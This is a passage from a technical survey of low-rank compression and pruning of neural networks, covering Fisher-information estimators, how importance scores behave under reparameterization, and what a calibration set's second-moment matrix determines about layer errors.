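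Estimators differ in how they treat these pairs. The usual version, K-FAC-expand, keeps only the terms that pair a token with itself. K-FAC-reduce sums over the tokens first, so it includes the cross terms. Shampoo², which was derived from a training optimizer, seeks the Kronecker product nearest to F, as GFWSVD does, and includes any cross terms F contains.

Thoma and colleagues also proposed FACTS, an estimator that drops the cross terms but keeps the link between a token's activation and its gradient. It replaces A with the average of ‖gₜ‖²xₜxₜᵀ, which gives more weight to tokens with large gradients, and G with the average of ‖xₜ‖²gₜgₜᵀ. It then divides by a normalizing constant. In the one-weight example with x and g nonzero on the same tokens, both averages and the constant equal ½, so FACTS gives the correct value, ½.

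They cut the computation of two image classifiers without retraining, DeiT-B by half and Swin-B by about 40%. The table compares accuracy on ImageNet with each approximation's similarity to the empirical Fisher on other images, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Estimator | DeiT-B, similarity | DeiT-B, accuracy % | Swin-B, similarity | Swin-B, accuracy % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | | 83.3 | | 85.1 |
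| GFWSVD | 0.174 | 71.0 | 0.117 | 52.2 |
| Shampoo² | 0.166 | 77.2 | 0.177 | 75.9 |
| K-FAC-reduce | 0.129 | 67.0 | 0.138 | 56.5 |
| K-FAC-expand | 0.119 | 75.9 | 0.103 | 75.3 |
| FACTS | 0.128 | 77.5 | 0.127 | 76.6 |

On DeiT-B, the estimator with the highest similarity had nearly the lowest accuracy. K-FAC-expand had the lowest similarity on both models, but its accuracy was 9 and 19 points higher than that of K-FAC-reduce. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the cross terms mostly reflect the fixed layout of images, in which neighbouring patches resemble each other. Matching this pattern raises the similarity but doesn't help to choose directions.

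GFWSVD's target cannot fully explain its failure, because Shampoo² aims at the same kind of fit and did far better. Thoma and colleagues found that GFWSVD's factors could be close to singular, which makes the inverses in the last step amplify small errors. Memory limits had also forced them to give GFWSVD gradients averaged over 64 images. All the similarities are low. Sampling noise may explain some of the mismatch, but similarities this low are hard to reconcile with the idea that one Kronecker product describes F well.

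The same experiments roughly show how much the gradient side adds. With the same amount of computation on DeiT-B, SVD-LLM, which uses only A, scored 75.0%, K-FAC-expand, which adds G, scored 75.9%, and FACTS scored 77.5%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain from whitening the inputs. FACTS also did well in a brief trial on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, but the cross terms were less regular there, so the explanation based on image layout may not apply to language models.

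### Inputs that have shifted

Low-rank compression shifts the inputs of later layers, as pruning does. Let x be a layer's input in the original network and x′ its input after earlier layers are compressed. The most natural target seems to be making the compressed layer's output W′x′ match the original output Wx, and Sinha and Fleuret (2026) derive a closed-form solution for this in *AA-SVD*.

Let A′ = E[x′x′ᵀ] = S′S′ᵀ and C = E[xx′ᵀ]. With no limit on rank, the best linear map from shifted inputs to original outputs is WCA′⁻¹, the solution of an ordinary least-squares regression. The remaining steps are those of whitened truncation, which multiplies this map by S′, truncates the result, and multiplies by S′⁻¹. In the earlier example of a weight of 1 whose input had fallen from 2 to 1.8, CA′⁻¹ is 3.6/3.24 = 1.11, which restores the original output of 2.

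Sinha and Fleuret compared this target with three others on LLaMA-7B, with 40% of the parameters removed. They also tried a refinement step, which adjusts all the factors in a transformer block by gradient descent until the block's output on shifted inputs resembles the original block's output on original inputs. The uncompressed model has a perplexity of 5.68 and an average accuracy of 55%.

| What the truncation matches | Perplexity, no refinement | Perplexity, refined | Accuracy, refined, % |
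|---|---|---|---|
| W′ to W | about 500,000 | 10.93 | 45 |
| W′x to Wx | 13.11 | 8.35 | 44 |
| W′x′ to Wx′ | 14.87 | 8.54 | 44 |
| W′x′ to Wx | 12.19 | 8.52 | 43 |

Before refinement, the new target gives the lowest perplexity, but only by 0.9 over ordinary whitening. After refinement, ordinary whitening on the original inputs gives the lowest perplexity. The final AA-SVD method uses it, and so accounts for the shift only during refinement. Refinement matters far more than the choice of target. It brings even plain truncation down to 10.93, below every unrefined whitened version, and that model is at least as accurate as the others. Whitening lowered perplexity on WikiText-2, whose training portion supplied the calibration text, without a matching gain on the reasoning tests.

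On LLaMA-3-8B at the same compression, AA-SVD reached a perplexity of 13.66 and SVD-LLM 76.31. Tang and colleagues got more mixed results when they compressed Mistral-7B by 20% with both methods, using a mixture of encyclopedic, programming and mathematical text for calibration. AA-SVD was better at writing code, averaging 25.3% against 21.9%, and the two tied on multiple-choice questions at 45.4%. AA-SVD had the worse average perplexity on three collections of text, 63.2 against 50.4.

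Odema, De Micheli and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs*, measured how far activations drift in a compressed Llama-3.2-3B. The squared error of the activations, as a share of their squared size, grew from nearly 0.01 at layer 5 to 0.27 at the last layer. To reduce this error, they passed the calibration set through each newly compressed layer before collecting statistics for the next. They added this step to UniQL, which compresses related matrices together.

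With 40% of Llama-3.2-3B removed, the correction raised average accuracy on five tests from 48.9% to 50.4%. Over three further random seeds the gain was 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between seeds, and on Llama-3.2-1B there was no gain. On Qwen2.5-32B, the correction raised perplexity from 20.50 to 24.16 and lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 57.4% and the MMLU score from 32.4% to 27.2%. Odema and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more resilient to drift, but resilience would not explain why the correction lowered the MMLU score by five points; it would only explain a correction that made no difference.

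One possible reason is that recalibration fits each layer to inputs that are already damaged, and estimates their statistics from only 128 samples. Sinha and Fleuret raise a similar concern about methods that rely only on shifted inputs.

### Statistics from the model's own text

A compressed model's inputs also shift in a way that recalibration on fixed text cannot reveal. When the model writes an answer, each token becomes part of its next input, so early mistakes change everything that follows. Multiple-choice tests barely measure this effect. On Qwen3-8B with 20% removed, Tang and colleagues found that SVD-LLM lowered the average multiple-choice score from 74.3% to 43.5%, but the programming score fell from 78.4% to zero and the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 88.7% to 1.4%.

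Their method, GA-SVD, therefore collects A and G from generated text. It first compresses the model with SVD-LLM and uses the compressed model to continue 256 prompts. It then runs the original and compressed models on these continuations and computes the divergence between their predictions at every generated token. The gradients of this divergence at each layer's output give G, and the activations on the generated tokens give A. Finally, it returns to the original weights and compresses them with two-sided whitening, searching for the best rank for each matrix.

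With 20% of the parameters removed, the results were as follows.

| Model | Measure | Original, % | SVD-LLM, % | GA-SVD, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Programming | 40.4 | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 40.4 | 14.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Programming | 78.4 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 88.7 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Programming | 89.2 | 34.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 89.0 | 31.2 | 63.1 |

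The gains on Qwen3-32B are large, but removing a fifth of the parameters still lowered its score on each measure by about 25 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its ability in mathematics.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from generated text. Tang and colleagues removed one component at a time on Mistral-7B. Without the generation-aware whitening, the score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 20.7% to 19.1%, a difference of fewer than three of its 164 problems, and GSM8K fell from 18.5% to 18.1%. Without the rank search, HumanEval fell further, to 16.7%. When they took the gradients from the ordinary language-modelling loss instead, the model did slightly worse on all three tests than without the new whitening. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they don't support the idea that adding any version of G must improve on A alone.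 The components may matter more on the Qwen models, where the gains were larger, but Tang and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on them.

### How many directions each layer keeps

Whitening ranks the directions within one matrix but does not determine how to divide a total budget among hundreds of matrices. That division can matter more than the choice between good weightings. In Thoma and colleagues' main comparison, FACTS scored 77.5% on DeiT-B and 65.9% on a more heavily compressed Swin-B with equal compression everywhere, and 81.3% and 74.9% with ranks chosen layer by layer. To choose the ranks, they compressed each layer alone at five strengths, measured how much the model's output distribution changed, and used an optimization program to find the combination with the smallest estimated change within the budget.

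The simplest rule is to pool the singular values of WS from all layers and discard the smallest. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on LLaMA-7B with 40% of the parameters removed, and perplexity rose to 32,750. This is probably because activations grow with depth, so whitened singular values of the same size in different layers can correspond to different changes in loss.

Their Zero Sum SVD converts them with gradients. Removing component i of WS changes the loss, to first order, by

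ΔLᵢ ≈ −σᵢ uᵢᵀHvᵢ,

where H is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, multiplied by the inverse of Sᵀ. The estimate can be negative, which predicts that removal would improve the model. Within each matrix, the method removes components from the smallest singular value upwards. Across matrices, it keeps a running total of the predicted changes. If the total is above zero, it next removes a component with a negative prediction, and otherwise one with a positive prediction, always taking the candidate with the smallest predicted effect.

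At the same compression, this rule gave a perplexity of 11.4. Ignoring the sign and removing the components with the smallest predicted effect gave 12.0, so balancing the total helps only modestly. Removing the components with the most negative predictions, which were predicted to improve the model most, gave 369,350. First-order predictions can evidently identify directions that hardly matter, but not directions whose removal would help. This is expected near the end of training, when the gradient is small and curvature dominates.

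Abbasi and colleagues tried the diagonal Fisher, a crude approximation of curvature, in place of the first-order score. It did no better, with a perplexity of 11.98. They attribute the small loss in performance to the missing off-diagonal terms and suggest trying Kronecker factors next.

Zero Sum SVD's lead also depends on the test text. On WikiText-2, the source of its calibration data, its perplexity was 11.44, better than the 13.54 of Dobi-SVD, which learns the ranks by gradient descent. On the web text C4, its perplexity was 34.13, worse than Dobi-SVD's 23.54.

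Nguyen, Hofstee and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models*, try to allocate compression rates across layers without a search. They start from the second-order estimate of the loss, ignore interactions between layers, and treat all outputs of a layer as equally important. The predicted increase in loss is then half the sum of the layers' weighted errors. If every layer's error declined along the same curve as its budget grew, each layer's best budget would depend only on its Fisher information per parameter. They found this condition roughly holds for BERT, a small language model from 2018, but fails for LLaMA-2-7B.

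Despite the inexactness, one of their rules uses each matrix's share p of the total Fisher information and compresses the matrix by a factor proportional to 1 − p. Compression then varies only slightly between matrices. With 200 matrices and an average compression factor of 2, a matrix with ten times the average share keeps 52.4% of its parameters, and one with no Fisher information keeps 49.8%.

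The other rule solves the budget problem directly by adding, at each step, the component that retains the most Fisher information per parameter. It is optimal for the estimated loss, but it can destroy a large network. It gives almost no rank to layers whose singular values are all similar, which changes the network far too much for a second-order estimate to describe. Here too, the formula is most dangerous when it is fully optimized. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this failure by guaranteeing every layer a minimum rank.

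Across low-rank compression, pruning and quantization of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, Fisher-guided allocation reportedly matched or beat equal budgets and two competing allocation methods in all but one setting. The largest gain came from quantization. LLaMA-3's perplexity was 402 with 3 bits for every layer and 19.3 with more bits for sensitive layers and fewer for others. However, the equal-budget baseline looks unusually weak. Its perplexity at 4 bits was 1,497, worse than at 3 bits. In the G2PTQ comparison, by contrast, ordinary GPTQ at 3 bits lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy by only 5.2 points.

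## Which importance scores survive a change of parameterization

A ReLU neuron outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one has a single incoming weight and a single outgoing weight, both 0.5. If we multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the neuron's output becomes ten times larger, but the next layer receives the same input as before. The network therefore computes the same function with weights of 5 and 0.05. Magnitude pruning ranked the two weights equally before the change and now deletes the outgoing weight first, although deleting either one still removes the neuron's whole contribution.

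A *reparameterization* changes a network's weights without changing the function it computes. Such changes are common in practice, and AWQ's rescaling of weights and inputs is one example. Many language models also multiply each activation by a learned gain just before a weight matrix, and an engineer can fold the gain into the matrix. Attention layers allow more than rescaling. Only a weighted average over tokens separates a head's value matrix from its output matrix, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. A score that changes under these operations depends partly on how we write the weights, not just on the function the network computes.

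### How Fisher information transforms

Let θ′ be the new weights and J the matrix of derivatives ∂θ′ᵢ/∂θⱼ. A small change δ to the old weights corresponds to δ′ = Jδ in the new ones. The log-probabilities are the same in both versions, so the chain rule gives s = Jᵀs′ for the score, or s′ = J⁻ᵀs, where J⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Averaging the products of the entries gives

F′ = J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹,

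and therefore

δ′ᵀF′δ′ = δᵀJᵀJ⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹Jδ = δᵀFδ.

For a small parameter change δ and Fisher information matrix F, the quadratic form δᵀFδ keeps the same value when δ and F are both converted to a new parameterization. This is because half of it approximates the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the change, and that divergence depends only on the distributions.

Rescaling is the case θ′ᵢ = cᵢθᵢ. The matrix J is then diagonal, and F′ᵢᵢ = Fᵢᵢ/cᵢ². Each squared weight is multiplied by cᵢ², so the product θᵢ²Fᵢᵢ stays the same even though both factors change. For a numerical example, suppose the ReLU neuron's input is always 1 and the loss is squared error with unit noise, so that F is the mean squared derivative of the output.

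| Score | Incoming, before | Outgoing, before | Incoming, after | Outgoing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude \|θ\| | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Fisher value F | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 25 |
| θ²F | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

After the change, the incoming weight has 100 times the magnitude of the outgoing one, but the outgoing weight has 10,000 times the F. The product is still the same for both, and it equals the true squared error from deleting either weight, since the output falls from 0.25 to 0.

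Rescaling a layer therefore does not change the Fisher pruning score or the distance √F·|θ| of Berman and colleagues, who point out that rescaling can reorder a ranking by weight magnitude. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation is also unchanged, because it multiplies F by the squared change in each parameter. Scores that use F alone do change, including the one Wang and colleagues use to select weights. Their normalized score does not, because it is a ratio of two gradient averages that rescaling changes by the same factor.

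The Hessian follows the same rule as F under linear changes, but under nonlinear changes it does so only where the gradient is zero. For example, the loss L = θ has zero curvature everywhere, but substituting θ = η² gives L = η², whose curvature is 2. F contains only first derivatives, so it follows the rule at every point.

### Mixing parameters

Rescaling changes each weight separately, but other changes of parameterization mix them. To see the effect of mixing, take the earlier model whose output is θ₁ + θ₂ with unit noise, so that all four entries of F are 1, and let θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = −2. Setting both weights to zero moves the output from 1 to 0. The full quadratic form gives θᵀFθ = (3 − 2)² = 1, the correct squared change in output, while using only the diagonal of F gives 9 + 4 = 13.

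We can describe the same model by the sum u = θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and the difference v = θ₁ − θ₂ = 5. The output is now u, so F′ has a 1 for u and zeros everywhere else. In these coordinates the diagonal gives 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 = 1. The diagonal estimate for the same change has fallen from 13 to 1 only because we changed coordinates, while the full form gives 1 both times. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) state in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* that the diagonal of F transforms correctly only when each new parameter depends on a single old one. Berman and colleagues argue for their score partly by citing the invariance of Fisher distance, but the version they compute uses the diagonal, so it is invariant only to rescaling.

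How much invariance matters depends on what will be done to the weights. Pruning sets single weights to zero. A zero stays zero after rescaling, but mixing generally turns a matrix with many zeros into one with none. Deleting θ₁ is not equivalent to deleting u or deleting v, so a score for single weights can't reasonably be expected to be invariant to mixing. Low-rank truncation can reasonably be expected to pick the same approximation in either parameterization, because multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices does not change its rank. In quantization, even rescaling changes the operation, because the permitted values stay fixed when the weights are rescaled. AWQ exploits this effect, which a score that ignored the parameterization would not capture.

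Linearly mixing the weights in a group can leave the group's score unchanged. Theis and colleagues' mask score for a feature map uses the sum of θg over the map's outgoing weights. This sum stays the same under any invertible linear change θ′ = Jθ of those weights, because θ′ᵀg′ = θᵀJᵀJ⁻ᵀg = θᵀg. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) proposed a closely related quantity for each neuron, wᵀHw, where w holds the neuron's weights and H is the Hessian with respect to them. Replacing H with F gives the mean square of wᵀg. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, this is twice the saliency of a mask on the neuron's output.

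The score that He and colleagues use for an expert's intermediate dimensions also pools weights, but it averages squared gradients without multiplying by the weights. In the gated layers of most current language models, one of the two matrices that produce an intermediate value enters linearly. We can therefore multiply that matrix's row for the value by 10 and divide the matching outgoing weights by 10 without changing the layer's output. The squared gradients for the row fall by a factor of 100, those for the outgoing weights rise by a factor of 100, and the dimension can move far up the ranking.

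### Testing the layer-wise scores

For a layer y = Wx, a change of input coordinates replaces x with Mx and W with WM⁻¹. A change of output coordinates replaces W with NW, and the next layer undoes N. The architecture limits M and N to rescaling and reordering neurons between two ReLU layers, but allows any invertible matrices inside an attention head.

Multiplying input j by c and dividing its weights by c leaves the Wanda scores |Wᵢⱼ|·‖xⱼ‖ unchanged. Multiplying output i by c multiplies every score in row i by c, which keeps their order within the row. Wanda ranks weights within each row, so neither rescaling changes which weights it deletes. If weights are ranked across the whole layer instead, rescaling an output can change which ones are deleted. In the earlier two-neuron example, ranking across the layer deleted both of the second neuron's weights. Multiplying those weights by 10 raises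 their scores from 0.02 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 1. The first neuron's scores are 0.2 and 0.5, so the same ranking now deletes one weight from each neuron.

Invariance to rescaling is at best part of the reason row-wise ranking works well in language models. Sun and colleagues found that row-wise ranking had no such advantage in image classifiers, where rescaling is just as possible.

SparseGPT's score, wⱼ²/[A⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, is also unchanged by input rescaling, since the numerator and denominator change by the same factor. In practice this is only approximate, because the method adds a constant to the diagonal of A before inverting it, and this constant does not scale with each input. Rescaling an output can also change which weights the method deletes, because it compares weights from different rows within a block.

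Low-rank truncation of WS does better on the input side, where its ranking of directions survives every invertible change of basis. If the inputs become Mx, the weights become WM⁻¹ and the second moment becomes MAMᵀ, which has MS as a valid factor. The product is still WM⁻¹MS = WS. Any other factor differs from MS only by a rotation on the right, which doesn't change the singular values. On the output side, a change of basis N turns the matrix into NWS, and its singular values generally change unless N is a rotation. In the earlier example, WS was diag(0.3, 1), so truncation to rank 1 kept the second direction. Measuring the first output in units ten times smaller makes the matrix diag(3, 1), so truncation keeps the first direction instead.

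Two-sided whitening corrects this dependence on the output coordinates. When the outputs change from y to Ny, the weights W become NW and the output gradients g become N⁻ᵀg, so the factor R of G becomes N⁻ᵀR. The matrix to truncate is then RᵀN⁻¹NWS = RᵀWS, the same as before.

K-FAC also suggests ranking weight directions by their curvature. If uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, the curvature along the direction uᵢvⱼᵀ is λᵢμⱼ. This ranking uses the same two matrices as two-sided whitening but lacks its invariance. Rescaling an input can change both the directions and their order. For the earlier pair of inputs with correlation 0.9, the eigenvectors of A are the sum and the difference of the inputs, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If we multiply the first input by 10, the eigenvalues become about 100.8 and 0.19, and the leading eigenvector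 points almost entirely along the first input.

Like F alone, the eigenvalue product changes with the parameterization, because it measures curvature for a step of length 1, and which steps have length 1 depends on the coordinates. A direction with exactly zero curvature still has δᵀFδ = 0 in every parameterization, but the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues depend partly on the parameters' units.

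| Ranking | Inputs rescaled | Outputs rescaled | Inputs mixed | Outputs mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude or F alone, across a layer | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| θ²Fᵢᵢ | same | same | changes | changes |
| Wanda, within rows | same | same | changes | changes |
| Singular values of W | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Singular values of WS | same | changes | same | changes |
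| Singular values of RᵀWS | same | same | same | same |
| K-FAC eigenvalue products | changes | changes | changes | changes |

The singular values of W and the K-FAC products do survive rotations, which preserve lengths.

### What sharpness research found out about curvature

The best-known warning about coordinates comes from research on generalization. Researchers had proposed that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss curves little. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of flatness cannot support this explanation without further conditions. Multiplying one ReLU layer by α and the next by 1/α leaves every prediction the same, but they proved that a suitable α makes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large. In the two-weight neuron, if the model fits its data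 perfectly, the largest eigenvalue is the sum of the squared weights, so changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 5 and 0.05 raises it from 0.5 to about 25.

In deep networks, the same transformation can inflate all the nonzero eigenvalues except about as many as the smallest layer has weights. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the region around a minimum in which the loss hardly changes, but by that definition every minimum is infinitely flat.

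Petzka and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with four initialization schemes and four batch sizes, nine times each. The trace of the last hidden layer's Hessian, multiplied by the squared size of the weights, correlated at 0.91 with the gap between training and test error. When they rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25, the Hessian measures that left out the squared weight size lost nearly all their correlation with the gap, while the measures that included it did not change.

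However, Petzka and colleagues had to apply that rescaling by hand. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima reached by ordinary training, flatter ones tend to generalize better. Training often includes a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favors some equivalent networks over others. For the neuron, this sum is 0.5 in the first version and about 25 in the second. For a fixed product of the two weights, the sum is smallest when they are equal, so the penalty pushes them towards the same size. This probably helps explain why magnitude pruning works as well as it does, and it means that failing an invariance test is a weaker objection to a score in practice than in theory.

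### Čencov's theorem

Many quantities are invariant, so invariance to coordinates alone would not single out Fisher information. The argument that does so concerns the outputs. Suppose an outcome of probability p splits at random into two, with chances q and 1 − q that do not depend on the model. The split adds no information about which model produced the data, so it should not affect how far apart two models are. If p changes by a small amount u, the Fisher metric counts u²/p. After the split it counts

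(qu)²/(qp) + ((1 − q)u)²/((1 − q)p) = u²/p.

The plain squared change u² fails this test. An even split cuts it in half.

Čencov proved in 1972 that the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that keeps distances the same when an outcome is split into several that share its probability in fixed proportions. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) states the result for families of metrics (rules for measuring small changes), with one metric for each number of outcomes. If splits never affect the distances, the squared length of a change must be a constant times Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and uᵢ is the change in that probability. This covers a language model's next-token distribution, which has finitely many outcomes.

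Similarly, for continuous outputs, re-encoding the data should make no difference. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) give an example from image models in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. Converting 20 photographs from one colour format to another changed their log-likelihoods by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, enough to affect whether a detector flags an image as unusual. But the conversion multiplies the probability density by a factor that doesn't involve the weights, so the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights doesn't change, and neither does F, which averages products of these gradients.

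Chentsov's theorem supports less than people sometimes claim. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, observes that the later, more general versions require a metric on a huge space of distributions, so a particular model could still have some other natural metric. Dowty rules this out for exponential families, which include the Gaussian and the coin flip but not deep networks in general. The theorem also covers only the full metric, not how to reduce F to one number per weight, the step where most of the practical scores lose their invariance.

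### Is invariance a reason to prefer Fisher information?

Kristiadi and colleagues think invariance should not decide the matter, because in their view any metric is invariant if it is transformed correctly along with the parameters. Their example is the loss L = Σθᵢ² with new parameters ψ = 3θ. The Hessian's diagonal entries fall from 2 to 2/9, which makes the loss look flatter. But measuring lengths in θ implicitly uses the identity matrix as the metric, and the diagonal entries of that metric become 1/9 in the new coordinates. Dividing the Hessian's entries by the metric's gives 2 in both cases. By the same reasoning, magnitude pruning is invariant if one converts back to the original coordinates by computing |ψ|/3. They add that the empirical Fisher, like F, transforms correctly without keeping track of the original coordinates.

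This remedy does not help in the ReLU example, though. The networks with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) are two points in the same parameter space, with the same metric, and nothing in the second network identifies the first as its original form. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish such symmetries from changes of coordinates and leave them to future work. F handles both cases because we compute it from the network's outputs, which are the same for both networks. This is an advantage over magnitude when we download a model with an unknown history. The empirical Fisher shares this advantage, so the choice between it and F has to depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

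In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) tried to use the invariance of F by defining sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H. At a minimum, F and H transform by the same rule, so the factors of J cancel and the trace stays the same. But in a ReLU network, we can always scale up a neuron's incoming weights slightly and scale down its outgoing ones to match without changing the output. F is zero along that direction and has no inverse, so the definition fails for the networks that Dinh and colleagues used.

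In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues therefore replaced F with its diagonal, added a small constant λ, and summed Hᵢᵢ/(Fᵢᵢ + λ). When they rescaled the layers, ordinary sharpness rose dramatically. The Fisher version was "substantially more stable" but still changed. They attribute this change to the empirical Fisher, which they say does not follow the transformation rule when re-estimated at the new weights. They call it the empirical Fisher even though they draw the labels from the model.

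That explanation conflicts with Kristiadi and colleagues' analysis, in which the empirical Fisher follows the rule, and its diagonal does too under rescaling. The constant λ is a likelier cause, because without it each ratio Hᵢᵢ/Fᵢᵢ would stay the same apart from sampling noise. With λ at 10⁻⁶, the value they give for their Fisher estimates, a weight with Hᵢᵢ = Fᵢᵢ = 10⁻⁶ contributes 0.5. If we multiply the weight by 10, both values drop to 10⁻⁸ and the weight contributes only about 0.01. Their suggested remedy, K-FAC, would help with changes of basis within a layer, as the test of two-sided whitening shows, but it would not give invariance to arbitrary reparameterizations.

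Their results also give little reason to think that the invariant Fisher measure predicts test performance better than ordinary sharpness. On MNIST, it was about 500 times ordinary sharpness at batch sizes of both 128 (12,285 against 24.6) and 512 (71,656 against 143.7), so the two measures carried nearly the same information. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with Adam was flatter than one trained with plain stochastic gradient descent by the Fisher measure, but sharper by the ordinary one. Adam's network was slightly less accurate (79.4% against 80.3%), which fits the ordinary measure.

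### Dependence on the data remains

A score can pass every test above and still depend on the calibration set. For a model that predicts y from x, Montúfar and colleagues show that fixing a distribution q(x) over inputs gives the squared length

Σₓ q(x) Σ_y u(y|x)²/p(y|x),

where u(y|x) is the change in the probability of y. Each input's Fisher metric counts in proportion to how often the input occurs. They also derive a version from invariance requirements alone, and it weights all inputs equally. Which to use, they conclude, depends on the problem and on whether a natural distribution of inputs is known. For a language model, equal weight for every possible text would mean mostly gibberish, so someone has to choose q, and in practice they choose it by picking a calibration set.

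Suppose weight a has θ²F = 1 on computer code and 0 on prose, while weight b has 0.1 on both. If half the calibration text is code, a scores 0.5 and b scores 0.1, so a pruning method deletes b first. If 5% is code, a scores 0.05 and the method deletes a first. Each ranking is correct for its own mixture of text, and rescaling the weights changes neither ranking.

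## What a second moment determines exactly and what it leaves open

A calibration set can contain hundreds of thousands of activation vectors per layer, and most of the compression methods above reduce them to a single matrix. This matrix keeps all the activation information needed to calculate the average squared error of one linear layer, but it may lose information needed to predict other quantities.

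### Average errors

The layer error tr(ΔAΔᵀ) depends on the data only through A. If two calibration sets have the same A, any weight change Δ causes the same average error on both, whether it comes from pruning, rounding or low-rank approximation. Storing every activation would therefore not change the objective that GPTQ or SparseGPT minimizes.

No summary smaller than A would give the mean squared error of every weight change. Raising the weight from input j to one output by 1 gives a mean squared error of Aⱼⱼ, and raising the weights from inputs j and l to that output by 1 each gives Aⱼⱼ + Aₗₗ + 2Aⱼₗ, so these errors determine every entry of A. Because A is symmetric, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Adding an input that always equals 1 extends A to cover changes to the layer's constant terms, and the enlarged second moment then includes the mean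 of every other input.

Fisher information does the same for the whole network's output, but only for small changes. For a small parameter change δ, the Fisher matrix F determines the leading term of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, ½δᵀFδ. For larger changes, this term can greatly underestimate the divergence, as when we delete a weight upstream of a saturated output.

### Two inputs with the same second moment

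As we saw with the two-input neuron, a rare but strong input can have the same second moment as a weak, constant one. Suppose one input to a layer is always 0.1 or −0.1, and another is 10 or −10 once in 10,000 cases and zero otherwise, with both signs equally likely. Both have mean zero and second moment 0.01, because 0.1² = 0.01 and 10²/10,000 = 0.01. The table compares the effects of dropping each input when its weight is 3.

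| | Always ±0.1 | ±10 once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Second moment of the input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Largest error | 0.3 | 30 |

Dropping the weight on the rare input does 100 times less damage by mean absolute error, but 100 times more by largest error. The right measure depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants fluent text on average may care about the mean error, while someone who needs a particular rare input handled correctly will care about the largest error.

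More calibration data doesn't distinguish the two inputs, because both second-moment estimates converge to 0.01. One sample is enough for the input that is always ±0.1, but the estimate for the rare input converges slowly. Its standard error after N samples is about 1/√N, so estimating the second moment to within 10% takes about a million samples. With 10,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that the rare input is never active and its second moment is estimated as zero.

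### How large a rare error can be

The average does put a limit on rare errors. Let e be the error on a random input, let ε² be the mean of e², and let B be any set of inputs that occurs with probability p. Inputs outside B can't contribute a negative amount to the mean, so

ε² ≥ p · E[e² | B], and therefore E[e² | B] ≤ ε²/p.

The two sides are equal when all of the error falls inside B, as it does for the rare input, where the limit is 0.09/0.0001 = 900, or 30².

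Knowing all of A does not give a better limit. For any distribution of inputs, if we multiply every input by 1/√p, then keep each one with probability p and set the rest to zero, the second moment is still p · (1/p) · A = A. But for every weight change, the mean squared error on the inputs that remain active becomes ε²/p.

The limit is useful for common kinds of input. If 5% of the calibration text is computer code, the mean squared error on code is at most 20 times the overall average, but for a kind of text that makes up one part in 10,000, it can be as much as 10,000 times the average. The same proof works for the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it is also never negative. The divergence can average 0.001 nats per token even if it is 10 nats on one token in 10,000, which is enough to replace the model's prediction there completely.

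Real errors are usually less extreme. If the error of a layer's output were Gaussian with mean square 0.09, its root mean square over the worst 1 in 10,000 inputs would be about 1.2 instead of 30. But the Gaussian shape is an additional assumption, which we can't confirm from A.

One extra number can tighten the limit. Let v be the variance of e² across inputs. The covariance of e² with membership in B is p(E[e² | B] − ε²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps it at √(v · p(1 − p)). Dividing by p gives

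E[e² | B] ≤ ε² + √(v(1 − p)/p).

For the input that is always ±0.1, v is zero, so the error must be 0.3 every time. For the rare input, v is about 81 and the limit is again 900.

Once an engineer has chosen a weight change, measuring v takes one more pass over the calibration set. Predicting v for every possible change is much harder, because v depends on the averages of products of four inputs. At width 4,096 there are about 281 trillion such averages, counting duplicates. A method that searches for the best change can easily store A, but not all of these averages.

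### What a nonlinearity does with the error

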